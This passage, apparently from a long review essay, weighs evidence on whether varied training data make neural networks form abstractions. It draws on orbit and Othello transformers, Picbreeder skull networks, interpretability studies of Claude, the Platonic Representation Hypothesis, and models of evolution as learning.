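Liu, Sanborn and colleagues (2026), in *From Kepler to Newton*, found a problem at an earlier stage, in how the network received its data. Vafa and colleagues had divided each coordinate into 7,000 bins and treated each bin as a separate symbol, so at the start of training the representations of neighbouring bins were no more alike than those of distant ones. Even after training, a linear readout of these representations recovered positions only roughly (r² = 0.86). Liu and colleagues argue that a network with such distorted representations of position cannot calculate distances accurately enough to find the force. But they measured only the input layer. Internò and colleagues found that the force was easiest to read much deeper in the network, so later layers may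 correct some of the distortion.

In experiments on simple waves, more training data improved the map and finer bins made it worse. With 7,000 bins, the improvement slowed markedly as the data increased, so adding more data of the same kind would probably have been an inefficient way to improve the map.

Liu and colleagues instead gave the network continuous coordinates and added noise to the past positions during training, so that it learned to correct small errors. They then varied how many past positions the network could use. This matters because Newtonian motion is local in time. If the time step Δt is short, the next position is approximately

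r(t + Δt) ≈ 2r(t) − r(t − Δt) + a(t)Δt²

where r is now the planet's position and a is its acceleration due to gravity. The first two terms continue the planet's recent motion in a straight line, and the last bends the path. In Liu and colleagues' units, a planet at a distance of 1 has an acceleration of 1, so with a time step of 0.2 gravity moves its next position by about 0.04. A network that sees only the last two positions can get the first two terms easily, but it has to work out the acceleration to do better.

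The number of past positions changed what the network represented:

| Past positions available | r² for the force | r² for the shape of the ellipse |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | about 0.999 | about 0.9 |
| 100 | about 0.9 | about 0.998 |

The network encoded the force almost perfectly when given a short history, and it encoded the ellipse, a less general abstraction, when given a long one. The network that encoded the ellipse predicted orbits more accurately, with a lower training error, which Liu and colleagues attribute to its greater robustness to noise.

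The Newton-like network learned from narrower data than those in the original experiment, because every orbit had a single planet and a star of the same strength. With the star's strength fixed, the force depends only on the planet's position, so the network encoded how gravity weakens with distance but could not learn how it depends on mass.

The original data were broad in other respects, but they did not vary in a way that would distinguish Newton's laws from Kepler's. Vafa and colleagues left out the attraction between planets because it is small, so each planet followed its own ellipse. A network could get a perfect score by fitting the ellipses and timing the planets' movement along them. The network's failure to learn the law of gravitation is therefore evidence against the idea that general variety is enough to produce abstraction. It is weaker evidence against the diversity hypothesis,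 which predicts a feature only where the data vary at the corresponding level.

In *Where Structure Enters a World Model*, Christou, Kar and colleagues (2026) kept the symbols and added physical structure. They trained one network to predict both how a planet moves relative to its star and how the network's own representation of the planet would change between observations. After brief fine-tuning on forces, the average cosine between the predicted and true force directions was 0.544, compared with 0.337 for a plain network (1 would be perfect agreement). This is a clear improvement, but it is still far from Newton's law and comes from a single pretraining run.

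In the same experiments, accuracy and physical consistency did not always improve together. Adding the objective about changing representations to a network that already used relative positions reduced its average squared position error from 0.203 to 0.140. But the angular momentum of its predicted orbits varied more, while in real orbits it stays constant.

### Boards with the same legal moves

Vafa and colleagues found a similar mismatch in networks that learn the board game Othello from lists of moves. A trained transformer's top choice for the next move was legal 99.9 percent of the time. The general structure behind the legal moves is the arrangement of tiles on the board. But when the researchers fine-tuned the network on new questions, it tended to treat different boards alike if they allowed the same next moves. On a scale where 0 is no better than an uninformative model and 1 is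 perfect, it scored 0.46 at telling such boards apart and 0.63 at telling apart boards with different legal moves.

In another test, the researchers fine-tuned a network to reconstruct the board. Even when the reconstruction contained errors, it often allowed exactly the same moves as the real board. The network had kept the information its training score depended on and lost some of the rest. This is an abstraction by the usual definition, though a coarser one than they were looking for.

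The network had also kept some information about the board. When Vafa and colleagues fine-tuned it to judge which colour had more tiles, it was right 96 percent of the time, compared with 75 percent for a network not previously trained on Othello.

### Rules and statistical patterns

Tasks that follow an abstract rule usually also have statistical regularities that a learner can use without finding the rule. *Disentangling Abstraction from Statistical Pattern Matching in Human and Machine Learning* (2022) separates learning the rule from using the regularities by pairing each set of rule-based tasks with a control set that has closely matched statistics but comes from a different process. It compares people with meta-learning agents, networks trained on many related tasks so they can learn a new one quickly.

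People did better on the rule-based tasks than on the controls, while the agents typically did worse. If the agents had found the rules, they should have done better wherever the rules applied. The agents trained on many tasks, but a thousand tasks that follow one rule vary the details much more than the rule. People also already had years of experience with symmetry, copying and other regularities, so the two groups' experience was not equally broad.

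The experiment compares scores, so it shows what the agents did better at, not what their representations contained. The outcome could also depend on the number of tasks, as it did in Raventós and colleagues' regression experiments a year later, though the problem there was much simpler.

### Two networks that draw the same skull

Kumar, Clune and colleagues (2025), in *Questioning Representational Optimism in Deep Learning*, compare networks that behave identically but were found by different kinds of search. Each network draws one picture by taking a pixel's coordinates and distance from the centre and producing that pixel's colour. The finished picture shows the network's output for every possible input, and the researchers can display the activity of each hidden unit as a picture too.

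Some of the networks came from Picbreeder, a website where people bred pictures. A visitor saw 15 pictures and chose one or more as parents, and an evolutionary algorithm changed the networks that drew them, sometimes adding new units. There was no target picture. One line of descent led to a skull. Kumar and colleagues converted the skull's network into ordinary layers without changing what it computes. They also trained a network of the same shape from random weights, using gradient descent, to draw the same skull, which it did almost perfectly.

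The two networks were very different internally. In the Picbreeder network, left-right symmetry appeared in the early layers and persisted, and separate units corresponded to the skull's outline, eyes, nose and mouth. In the other network, the hidden units showed irregular patchworks, and symmetry appeared only in the output. *Are UFOs Real?* (2026) describes the same contrast between two networks that generate a butterfly image, where gradient descent produced asymmetric patterns that did not correspond to the butterfly's main structures.

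Kumar and colleagues gradually changed single weights in both networks. Some weights in the Picbreeder network controlled one meaningful property, such as how far the mouth opened, whereas changing weights in the other network distorted the whole picture. They call the second network's organisation a fractured entangled representation, and its opposite a unified factored representation. The representation is fractured because the network computes the two halves of the skull separately, although one computation could serve both, and entangled because changes that should be independent affect each other. The researchers hypothesise that ordinary training towards a fixed target tends to produce fractured entangled representations.

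An orderly network could look disordered if its features lie in directions that combine many units and the analysis uses other directions. Kumar and colleagues checked for this by examining other combinations of units and by changing many weights at once in random directions, and the difference between the networks remained. They chose the examples in their figures to show both networks at their best and published all the others.

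Kumar and colleagues suspect that the order of learning explains much of the difference. Among the skull's ancestors, symmetry appeared long before anything like a face, so later networks could build on it. The visitors who kept symmetrical pictures in effect rewarded symmetry as an intermediate step, whereas measuring error against a finished skull provides no such reward. The search algorithm alone doesn't seem to explain the difference. They cite an earlier experiment in which the same evolutionary algorithm produced much more bloated networks when it was given Picbreeder pictures as fixed targets.

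The experiment shows that gradient descent can reach a perfect score without representing a regularity that runs through all its training data. Learning the two halves of the picture separately used more units but did not lower the score. This is a limited test of the breadth claim, though, because the data were about as narrow as possible. They covered every pixel of one picture, so the network had no new cases to handle.

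Kumar and colleagues ask what would happen if one network had to draw two skulls, or eight, or trillions, but leave the experiment to future work. At some point the network might come to use one representation of symmetry for all the skulls, or it might just store more fragments and draw more accurately.

Follow-up work has made the contrast less sharp. *Compositionality Emerges in a Narrow Depth-Connectivity Regime* (2026) reports that gradient descent can find well-organised solutions to this kind of task if the network's depth and connection density are within a narrow range. *In Search of the Ingredients of Open-Endedness* (2026) replaced Picbreeder's human visitors with models that can interpret images. The resulting skull network changed smoothly when its weights changed and was less fractured than the one from gradient descent, but unlike the original Picbreeder network, it had no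 neat controls for features such as the eyes or mouth.

The internal difference may have practical effects that the score does not measure. *Unified Factored Representations Resist Catastrophic Forgetting* (2026) uses the same pairs of networks and argues that those with unified representations lose less of what they have learned when they are trained on something new.

### Addition by rules of thumb

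Language models train on far more varied data than a single picture, and they add numbers well. But *Arithmetic Without Algorithms* (2024) argues that they do this with a "bag of heuristics" instead of one general procedure. Each neuron responds to limited patterns and makes certain answers more likely. The study classifies one neuron, for example, as promoting results from 4 to 6. The model answers correctly when many such neurons promote the same answer.

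In 2025, Lindsey and colleagues found something similar in Anthropic's model Claude. According to Kumar and colleagues, Claude added 36 and 59 partly by using the rough rule that a number near 40 plus a number near 50 is about 92. That rule alone does not give the right answer, 95, but a second rule, that a number ending in 6 plus a number ending in 9 ends in 5, would be enough to correct the estimate.

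This example also shows how hard it is to say when a set of rules becomes an abstraction. The rule about last digits works for whole numbers of any length. The method taught in schools is also a set of rules, made up of a table of single-digit sums and a rule for carrying. It is more general than a bag of heuristics mainly because it applies the same table at every position, so it works on numbers longer than any in the exercises.

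Short sums do not require a general procedure for addition. If most of the sums in a model's training text have only a few digits, a few hundred overlapping rules may cover them, and a general procedure would improve the score only on rare long sums. In that case, variety in the length of the sums matters more than variety in the text as a whole. A fair test would train models on texts that differ only in the length of their sums, and check whether the same units carry out the addition at each digit position.

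### When more breadth is a good answer

Defenders of the hypothesis can reply that the data in each of these cases were not broad enough. This is clearly reasonable for the skull, since there was only one picture, and it is reasonable for the orbits if they say what should have varied. Suppose the simulated planets were heavy enough to pull each other off their ellipses. A network that only fitted ellipses would then make large errors, so the hypothesis predicts that a network that still performs well will encode forces, even with a long history. If a careful test of such a network found no forces or equivalent quantities, that would be a much stronger counterexample than the original experiment.

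A network trained on broader data could perform better by learning more special rules, without forming a more abstract representation. Kumar and colleagues give an example from older language models. GPT-3 correctly added up pencils, pens and erasers in all three trials, but gave the wrong total for chickens, ducks and geese in all three. GPT-4 got both right. It may have learned one way of counting for all objects, or it may have learned another special rule that covers the cases GPT-3 got wrong. Only examining the network's internal workings could distinguish these explanations.

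The defence that the data were not varied enough makes the hypothesis untestable unless breadth is defined independently of the result. If data count as sufficiently varied only once the abstraction appears, no experiment could contradict the hypothesis. Raventós and colleagues avoided this problem by counting regression tasks, but ordinary text has no equally clear unit, so a failure there is much easier to explain away.

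Defenders of the hypothesis also have to say in advance which abstraction they expect. Ellipses, sets of legal moves and rules about last digits all keep what many cases share and drop some of what differs. If any of these is enough, almost every network that handles new cases will confirm the hypothesis. If only Newton's law, the full board or the general procedure for addition counts, the claim that abstraction is necessary is much stronger, and the existing networks are at least provisional evidence against it.

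Broader data cannot be the whole explanation for abstraction. Liu and colleagues changed a network's main abstraction from Kepler's ellipses to Newton's forces by shortening its input history, without adding any new kinds of orbit. More varied orbits might have had the same effect on the network with the long history, but in the data used for the experiment, which abstraction the network learned depended on its architecture.

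## Evidence from large trained networks

The largest language models learn from far more varied data than any of the networks in the experiments above. If breadth produces abstraction, their representations should be highly abstract. But companies train these models to use or sell them, and researchers who study a finished model's representations usually cannot retrain it on narrower data to see whether they become less abstract.

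The oldest observation is that image networks progress from detecting edges in their early layers to detecting objects in their later ones. In 2015, Lenc and Vedaldi joined the early layers of one image network to the later layers of another through a simple trained connection. Huh, Cheung and colleagues recount in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* (2024) that a network trained on pictures of objects could be joined to one trained on pictures of places and still perform well, and that early layers were easier to exchange than later ones. Edge detectors therefore seem to form on almost any collection of photographs, while higher features depend more on what the photographs show. This fits the diversity hypothesis, but the order of the layers does not establish that networks build object features out of edge features.

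### Features shared between languages

A language model could learn English, French and Chinese separately and store three versions of every concept. A single feature that responds to smallness in all three languages would be more abstract than a separate feature for each.

Lindsey, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *On the Biology of a Large Language Model*, looked for such features in Claude 3.5 Haiku, a commercial model Anthropic released in October 2024. Single units in a language model often respond to several unrelated things, so the researchers trained a substitute for part of the network. The substitute has 30 million features, many of which respond to one recognisable concept. The researchers traced how these features influenced each other on individual prompts, and tested the main connections by suppressing features in the original model.

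In one test, researchers asked the model for the opposite of "small" in different languages. According to Anthropic's summary of the work, the same core features for smallness and oppositeness became active each time and triggered a concept of largeness, which the model translated into the language of the question. The proportion of features shared between languages was more than twice as high in Claude 3.5 Haiku as in a smaller model.

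This difference is the opposite of what we would expect if scarce capacity were the main cause of sharing, since a model with less room has more to gain from storing each concept only once. Perhaps the smaller model had not learned some of the concepts well enough in every language to share them. Comparing two models of different sizes is not enough to settle this. The comparison also varied the model rather than the number of languages, so it does not show whether adding languages increases sharing. Some breadth is necessary, since a model trained only on English has no other language to share features with.

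Given another prompt, "the capital of the state containing Dallas is", the model activated features for Texas before those for Austin. Suppressing the Dallas features weakened the Texas features, and replacing the Texas features with ones for California changed the answer to Sacramento. A test of recursion requires this kind of intervention, but here the model combined two facts, and Texas is not a more abstract version of Dallas. The model also used a shortcut in parallel with the two-step route.

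Lindsey and colleagues estimate that their method gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried. They selected successful cases and describe them as existence proofs, so their work shows that this model has abstract features, but not how much of its processing uses them.

### Where language models represent abstract content

Cheng, Doimo and colleagues (2024), in *Emergence of a High-Dimensional Abstraction Phase in Language Transformers*, ran text through five open models, including Llama 3 and Mistral. Each had 32 layers and between 6.5 and 8 billion parameters. In every layer, they measured the intrinsic dimension of the activity, which is roughly the number of independent directions in which it varies from one text to another.

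They estimated this from distances between neighbouring points. In a space of d dimensions, the number of neighbours within a distance r grows in proportion to rᵈ. Going from the k-th nearest neighbour to the 2k-th therefore multiplies the distance by about

2^(1/d)

which is 2 on a line, 1.41 on a plane and 1.07 in ten dimensions. The layers had 4,096 units, but the intrinsic dimension was only in the tens.

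In four of the models, the dimension had a peak that started around the sixth or seventh layer and had mostly ended by the twentieth. In the fifth, OPT, the peak came later. The peak disappeared when the researchers shuffled the words of the text. It was also absent from untrained models. In Pythia, whose developers published copies from different stages of training, it grew during training. So the peak depends on something the models learned, not just on their architecture.

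Cheng and colleagues trained small classifiers on each layer to find out what information it held. Across the peak, the classifiers became worse at recovering surface details such as sentence length, but they reached or came close to their best accuracy at detecting scrambled word order and words that made no sense in context. Accuracy at classifying film reviews and toxic comments also levelled off within the peak.

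Here the dimension rose as the content became more abstract, whereas it should have fallen if abstraction consisted only of discarding detail. The rise agrees better with the view that a network can separate factors without deleting them. But Valeriani and colleagues had earlier found the most semantic information at a low point in dimension after the peak, mainly in transformers for images and proteins. Cheng and colleagues think that differences in method may partly explain the conflict. Until someone resolves it, a high or low dimension alone is not a reliable sign of abstraction.

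The researchers describe a phase transition from surface to abstract processing rather than a series of levels, with grammar and meaning becoming readable in about the same layers. The abstract phase could contain finer levels, but a few classification tasks would probably not reveal them.

In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (2026), Gurnee and colleagues at Anthropic approached the middle layers differently, by asking which words the activity there tends to make the model produce, either immediately or later. For each layer ℓ they calculated the matrix

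J = average of ∂h_final / ∂h_ℓ

where h_ℓ is the activity in that layer and h_final is the activity in the last layer, at the same position in the text or a later one. The average covers a thousand prompts, which removes effects specific to one context. Multiplying a layer's activity by J, and then applying the model's usual step for choosing a word, gives a ranked list of words.

In Claude Sonnet 4.5, these lists were mostly noise in the first third of the network. From about 38 to 92 percent of the way through, they often contained concepts that appeared in neither the prompt nor the answer. For a prompt about the number of legs on the animal that spins webs, "spider" appeared in the middle layers. In the last few layers, the lists switched to the next word of the output.

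Abstraction therefore did not keep rising with depth. This makes sense for a system that has to produce particular words. Cheng and colleagues saw a similar return to specifics after the peak, where their classifiers tended to get better again at detecting individual words.

The word lists from early layers may be noisy because the method fails in those layers. Gurnee and colleagues checked this by feeding the model mixtures of the input codes for two countries and measuring its activity without the lists. In early layers, the activity changed smoothly with the proportions of the mixture, but from about 38 percent of the model's depth, it switched sharply from one country to the other. So the activity does change in character at that depth, even if the lists don't capture all of the change.

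The researchers also tested whether the model used these concepts. Replacing "spider" with "ant" in the middle layers changed the answer from 8 to 6. Similar swaps produced the intended answer on 70 percent of two-step questions for Sonnet 4.5 and the larger Opus 4.5, and on 54 percent for the smaller Haiku 4.5. When the model had to give the opposite of "small" in Chinese, the English word "big" appeared in the middle layers. Swapping it for "long" changed the answer to the Chinese word for "long".

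These representations never accounted for more than 10 percent of the variance in the activity, and about 25 words were active at a time. Removing the ten strongest at each position across a wide band of layers reduced accuracy on two-step questions to nearly zero but hardly affected sentiment classification or multiple-choice questions. Performance on mathematical problems also fell much less when the model could write out its steps.

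Changing a model's abstract representation of a language can affect one task without affecting another. In one experiment, a model read a passage in Spanish, and researchers replaced "Spanish" with "French" in its middle layers. The model then named Victor Hugo instead of Gabriel García Márquez when asked for a famous author in the language of the passage, but it still continued the passage in Spanish when asked to.

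This counts against a strong version of the necessity claim, because much of what a model does well on very broad data does not require the abstract concept to be in this flexible, reportable form. But the model must still represent Spanish in some way to write it, and that representation could be abstract too. The method also finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary, so it would miss an abstraction that has no short name.

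### The Platonic Representation Hypothesis

If broad data push networks towards a particular abstract description of the world, then networks trained separately should grow more alike. Huh and colleagues propose that networks are converging in this way on a shared statistical model of reality. They attribute the convergence to larger models and to more diverse data and tasks.

To measure how closely two networks align, the researchers took about a thousand pictures and, for each one, found the ten others that the first network represented most similarly. They then did the same with the second network. If three of the ten pictures were the same for both networks, the score for that picture was 0.3, and the average score over all the pictures was the networks' alignment. To compare a vision model with a language model, they gave the vision model the pictures and the language model the captions.

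"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" compared 78 vision models and tested each on 19 classification tasks. Models that did well on more tasks had representations more similar to each other's than weak models did. The paper also compared vision models with language models on 1,024 captioned pictures from Wikipedia. Language models that were better at predicting text tended to align more with the vision models, although the highest alignment score was only 0.16.

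Two unrelated networks would score about 10/1,023, or 0.01, for any one pair of layers. A score of 0.16 is well above chance, even allowing for Huh and colleagues' choice to report the best-matching pair of layers. But it also means that, on average, the two models share fewer than two of the ten nearest neighbours. Huh and colleagues leave open whether the remaining mismatch is noise or a real difference. Longer and more detailed captions raised the score, so some of the mismatch comes from information in the pictures that the captions leave out.

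"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" suggests three causes for the convergence of representations across networks. The multitask scaling hypothesis is that fewer representations work for many tasks than for a few, so adding tasks narrows the choice. The capacity hypothesis is that larger networks are more likely to be able to learn the best representation. Finally, deep networks may have a bias towards simple solutions that gets stronger as they grow, which would lead large networks to the same simple solution instead of many complicated ones.

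Only the first cause concerns breadth, and it is nearly a matter of logic, since an extra requirement can exclude solutions but never add any. The remaining solutions need not be abstract, because a network with enough capacity could also satisfy every requirement with a huge table of special cases. Ruling out that table requires the third cause, a bias toward simple solutions, and the networks that drew the same skull in different ways are a reason to doubt that gradient descent reliably has this bias.

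Capacity, the second cause, plays a different role in Orientale Caputo and colleagues' theory, where a network forms coarse distinctions because it lacks the capacity to represent details. Huh and colleagues argue that more capacity helps networks converge. Both could be right, because abstraction and agreement between networks are different properties, but evidence that large models agree does not support the claim that limited capacity produces abstraction.

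### Similarity scores and network size

Some of the apparent convergence is an artefact of measurement. Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026), in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis*, show that several common similarity scores rise as networks get wider, even when the networks have nothing in common. Suppose two unrelated networks have d₁ and d₂ units, and every unit has a variance of 1 and is independent of the others. Over n examples, the sum of the squared covariances between the networks' units is on average

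d₁d₂ / (n − 1)

Each accidental covariance is small, but a wide network has many of them. More examples reduce the problem, but the networks in the original comparison had layers with up to eight times as many units as there were examples. Deeper networks also have more pairs of layers, so the best-matching pair is more likely to score well by chance.

Gröger and colleagues corrected for both effects by shuffling which caption went with which picture and recalculating the score many times. They set the new zero at the level that only 5 percent of the shuffled scores exceeded. If that level is 0.4, for example, a raw score of 0.5 becomes (0.5 − 0.4)/(1 − 0.4), or about 0.17. They applied this to 204 pairs of vision and language models and calculated how closely each score followed the ability of the language model:

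| Similarity measure | What it compares | Correlation before correction | Correlation after correction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear CKA | Similarities among all examples | 0.86 | 0.45 |
| Procrustes distance | Overall shape of the two representations | 0.89 | 0.39 |
| Mutual nearest neighbours | Which examples are neighbours | about 0.85 | about 0.85 |
| CKNNA | Similarities among shared neighbours | about 0.87 | about 0.87 |

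Gröger and colleagues still find that models become more alike on Huh and colleagues' main measure. They conclude that as models improve, their representations become more similar in which examples are close together, but not in how far apart the examples are. They found the same pattern when they compared language models with video models, though only the larger video models showed the trend clearly.

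The choice of measure has therefore become central to the dispute. Huh and colleagues adopted a nearest-neighbour measure after early tests with CKA showed only a very weak trend. *Representation Alignment Rests on Linear Structure* (2026) objects that performance is linked to similarity only when similarity is measured by the overlap of nearest neighbours. That is slightly too strong, since the link also holds for CKNNA, although CKNNA also depends on neighbours. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (2026) points out that the local and global measures differ in what they compare as well as in scale, so the contrast between them is hard to interpret.

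The number of pictures affects what the score measures as well as the chance level. Among a thousand assorted pictures, the nearest neighbours of a spaniel may be other dogs, or just other animals. Among a million, they could all be spaniels, so two models' representations would have to match on much finer differences to get the same score. A score from 1,024 pictures probably mostly measures agreement about broad categories.

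Other critics accept that models become similar but reject the claim about reality. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) argues that representations cannot converge to the proposed endpoint, a probability distribution over events in the world, because it is not a representation. *The Concept of Representation in ML* (2026) raises an older problem from philosophy. If a feature responds to dogs and also to some wolves, correlations alone cannot determine whether it represents "dog" and is mistaken about the wolves, or represents "dog or wolf" and makes no mistake. Even if two networks shared that feature, their agreement would not show which concept they had learned.

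### Agreement without abstraction

As with the natural abstraction hypothesis, even complete agreement between the networks would be little evidence of how many levels of abstraction they had built. In Lenc and Vedaldi's experiment, the early layers, whose features are the least abstract, were the easiest to exchange.

Huh and colleagues illustrate convergence with colour. They arranged colours in a space using estimates of how often the colours occur near each other in photographs. The arrangement roughly matched one from a language model's representations of colour words, even though the model had learned from text alone. Both arrangements resembled the way people perceive colours. However, colour similarity is a fairly low-level property.

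Their mathematical argument also leads to an endpoint without levels. It imagines a world of separate events, and a learner that represents two events as similar if they tend to occur close together in time. Up to a constant, the similarity of events a and b becomes their pointwise mutual information,

log [ P(a, b) / (P(a)P(b)) ]

If two events each make up 10 percent of observations, the pair should make up 1 percent of all pairs by chance. If the pair makes up 5 percent instead, the similarity is log 5, or about 1.6. Pictures and words would produce the same similarities if both identified every event exactly. Huh and colleagues acknowledge that real captions do not.

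In this idealised world, the learners converge on a table of pairwise relationships. Groups of related events may stand out in the table, but the argument doesn't require a learner to represent those groups or combine them into larger ones. So the Platonic Representation Hypothesis could be entirely right even if the recursive part of the recursive-abstraction hypothesis is wrong.

### Broad and specialised models of the same size

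Newer models usually have more parameters than older ones and train with more computing power on more text, which is usually also more varied. Any of these differences could explain why larger models share more features between languages or align better with vision models. Training data may also overlap, and two models trained on much of the same internet will be similar in many ways for that reason alone. Measurements of a single model, such as Yang and colleagues' parallelism scores for Gemma 4, avoid the problem of comparing sizes but cannot show the effect of breadth either.

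Cheng and colleagues came closer to a controlled comparison by choosing five models of nearly the same size. Models that predicted text better had earlier peaks in dimension, with a rank correlation of 0.65 between the start of the peak and the prediction error. The correlation uses 15 combinations of a model and a text collection, but only five independent models. Those models also probably learned from similar mixtures of web pages, books and code, so the result does not test the effect of breadth.

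Huh and colleagues' data include one direct comparison. CLIP is a vision model that learned to match a wide range of pictures with their captions. CLIP models fine-tuned on the narrower task of sorting pictures into ImageNet's categories aligned less well with language models than CLIP models of the same size that weren't fine-tuned. We would expect this if specialisation removes shared structure. But the fine-tuning also replaced captions with category labels, and a model that stops learning from language might align less well with language models however varied its pictures are.

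Forty-nine of the same 78 vision models offer a better starting point because they share a small architecture, ResNet-18, and a type of training objective, but learned from different sets of images, some real and some synthetic. Huh and colleagues grouped these networks with the others by performance and did not rank the image sets by variety. Someone could rank them and test whether networks trained on more varied sets are more abstract, using a measure such as transfer to new conditions. The test would need to compare real photographs with other real photographs, since a network trained on artificial patterns may lack object features simply because it never saw an object.

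A fair test for language models would train two models of the same size on the same amount of text, one on a narrow collection such as legal documents and the other on a broad mixture that includes some of those documents. Researchers could then compare the models on legal text that neither had seen, using the measurements of dimension and the word lists from the middle layers. Raventós and colleagues held the amount of training fixed in this way for small regression problems, but none of the studies of large models did. If the specialised model had just as much abstract content in its middle layers, size or the amount of training would explain the findings in Claude better than breadth.

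## Natural selection described as a learning process

All the measurements of abstraction so far come from neural networks. An evolving population has no layers whose activity we can record, and natural selection changes only how common different genes are, so it is less obvious where an evolved abstraction would be. It could be in the way genes produce traits, in the gene networks that control a cell, or in a brain.

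### Where an evolved abstraction could be

The genotype-phenotype map is the developmental process that turns genes into traits, and it determines which traits a mutation changes together. Richard Watson, who models evolution on computers, gives limb length as an example in *Could evolution be smarter than we thought?* A mutation may lengthen only an animal's forelimbs, or both its forelimbs and hindlimbs. If the limbs usually change together, size acts as a single variable in development. This kind of abstraction is a property of a lineage and appears in how offspring differ from their parents. Individual animals don't use it to recognise anything.

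A gene-regulatory network is a set of genes that switch each other on and off, and it determines how a cell responds to chemical signals. An abstraction here would be a single response to a whole class of conditions, in an organism whose genes stay the same. *How to fit in* reports that modelled cells can sometimes produce the right response to combinations of conditions that their ancestors never met. Regulatory networks also carry out much of development, so the same network can contain both kinds of abstraction. A researcher would mutate the genes to find abstractions in development, and change the signals to find abstractions in the cell's responses.

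Researchers disagree about how much of the brain's content evolution put there. *Complex computation from developmental priors* lists behaviours that seem to need no learning, such as mice reacting to a looming shape and newly hatched turtles heading for the sea. Answering CuriousApe11 (2023) in *Natural Selection vs Gradient Descent*, the researcher Steven Byrnes argues that evolution mostly designed a learning algorithm, including the brain's architecture and its rewards, and that the algorithm learns the rest within a lifetime. Byrnes contrasts this with the view of Steven Pinker, Leda Cosmides and John Tooby, who give learning a smaller role. If Byrnes is right, a monkey's concept of a snake is mainly evidence about what learning builds, and only indirectly about what selection builds.

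### When selection follows the gradient

Under some conditions, selection and gradient descent provably follow the same path on average. Whitelam, Selin and colleagues (2020), in *Correspondence between neuroevolution and gradient descent*, analysed a single neural network that changes as follows:

1. Add a small random number to every weight. The numbers are independent and have a standard deviation of σ.
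2. If the error falls or stays the same, keep the change.
3. If the error rises by ΔU, keep the change with probability e^(−βΔU), where a larger β means stricter selection. Otherwise, restore the old weights.
4. Repeat.

No step calculates a gradient. But as σ becomes very small, the average change in the weights per step approaches

−(βσ²/2) × the gradient of the error

which is gradient descent with a learning rate of βσ²/2. If selection never keeps a harmful change, the average step still points straight downhill, but its length is about 0.4σ however steep the slope is.

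The result holds only on average. In a network with 10,000 weights under the strictest selection, each step moves the network about 0.4σ downhill and about 71σ in random other directions. The random movements partly cancel out while the downhill ones add up, so on a constant slope the downhill movement becomes larger after about 31,000 steps. Whitelam (2026), in *Why can genetic algorithms work in high-dimensional search spaces?*, extends the result to a simple genetic algorithm in which several mutated copies compete with their parent and the best one survives.

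These theorems assume conditions far from those in nature. Fitness must be a fixed function of the genes, and the genes must vary continuously, with tiny mutations equally likely in every direction. Real genomes are sequences of discrete letters, and one mutation can delete or duplicate a whole gene. Whitelam and colleagues say that more complicated schemes, such as those in which members of a population exchange information or the network's wiring changes, do not reduce to simple gradient descent.

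Where the conditions do hold, selection should succeed on staircases and fail on parities, as gradient descent does.

A broader comparison covers real populations too, but only because it assumes almost nothing. Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, writes any change in a set of average traits or weights as

Δθ = Mf + b + ξ

where f is the force towards better performance, M is a matrix that rescales the force in different directions, b is bias (such as momentum) and ξ is noise. In plain gradient descent, M is the same in every direction. In evolution, M describes how much each trait varies in the population and which traits vary together. If a population has no genetic variation in some direction, selection cannot move it that way.

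Frank describes the law as a notational partition of change, not an empirical hypothesis. It therefore holds for selection and gradient descent for the same reason it holds for most other learning algorithms, and it can't be used to determine whether any of them builds abstractions. It is useful mainly for showing where these algorithms differ.

### Valiant's evolvability

The computer scientist Leslie Valiant asked which behaviours evolution could produce in a reasonable time with reasonable resources. In his model, an organism meets conditions drawn at random from some distribution, and an ideal function gives the best response to each condition, either +1 or −1. As *A Complete Characterization of Statistical Query Learning with Applications to Evolvability* (2010) explains, selection on performance provides the only feedback about the ideal function, so a lineage gets no information about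 which of its responses were wrong.

Performance is the average product of the organism's response and the ideal response, so it is 1 when they always agree and 0 when they are unrelated. Suppose there are three cues, each equally likely to be +1 or −1, and the ideal response follows the majority. An organism that copies the first cue is right in six of the eight possible combinations of cues, so its performance is 0.5. A mutant that uses all three cues can improve on this.

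Suppose instead that the ideal response is the product of the three cues, a parity function. An organism that uses only one or two of the cues then has a performance of exactly 0, so selection has no partial solution to favour.

Vitaly Feldman proved in 2008 that evolution in this model is equivalent to a restricted kind of learning, in which the learner may choose a function and ask approximately how well it correlates with the ideal one, but may not examine individual examples. As *Robust Learning under Strong Noise via SQs* (2020) states, anything such a learner can learn can also evolve, and vice versa. *Evolution with Drifting Targets* (2010) proves that the equivalence still holds when the ideal function drifts.

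This is the firmest mathematical link between evolution and learning, and it makes the need for intermediate rewards precise. Gradient descent doesn't have this restriction in principle, because it can use individual examples, but ordinary networks also fail on parities. *Simulating Evolvability as a Learning Algorithm* (2025) points out that many computer experiments on evolving networks also use feedback on individual examples, so they fall outside Valiant's model.

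Like the theorems about agents and world models, this one covers only what an organism does. It does not establish whether the organism uses a general rule or a long list of special responses.

### Genes that selection favours together

In *How Can Evolution Learn?*, Watson and Szathmáry (2016) suggest that selection on the connections between genes resembles learning correlations. They present this as an opinion supported by formal results. Watson, Mills and colleagues (2015) set out the argument at length in *Evolutionary Connectionism*, beginning with the difference between improving a solution and improving a model of good solutions. For example, a mutation that directly lengthens a limb improves a solution, while one that makes the limbs grow in step changes which solutions later mutations will produce.

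Suppose a lineage moves back and forth between a habitat that favours tall animals and one that favours short ones. Mutations that only lengthen the forelimbs help in the first habitat and harm in the second, so they don't accumulate. A developmental connection that makes the hindlimbs match the forelimbs helps in both. Over time, the genome comes to encode the requirement the two habitats share, that all the limbs fit each other. In a single unchanging habitat, direct changes to each limb could have worked just as well. Variety therefore plays the role that the recursive-abstraction hypothesis assigns to it, at least for one level of abstraction.

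Frank's equation shows how the connection affects later evolution. Suppose each limb length has a variance of 1, and selection pushes both lengths upwards with a force of 0.5. If the lengths vary independently, each increases by 0.5. If their covariance is 0.8, each increases by 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.9. But if selection favours long forelimbs and short hindlimbs, the same covariance reduces the change in each to 0.5 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0.1, compared with 0.5 if they varied independently. So the abstraction speeds up evolution in a new habitat that shares the old pattern and slows it down in one that does not.

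Selection can prepare a lineage for an environment it has never met, contrary to a common objection, if that environment shares structure with earlier ones. A neural network likewise does well on new inputs that share structure with its training data, without having foreseen them.

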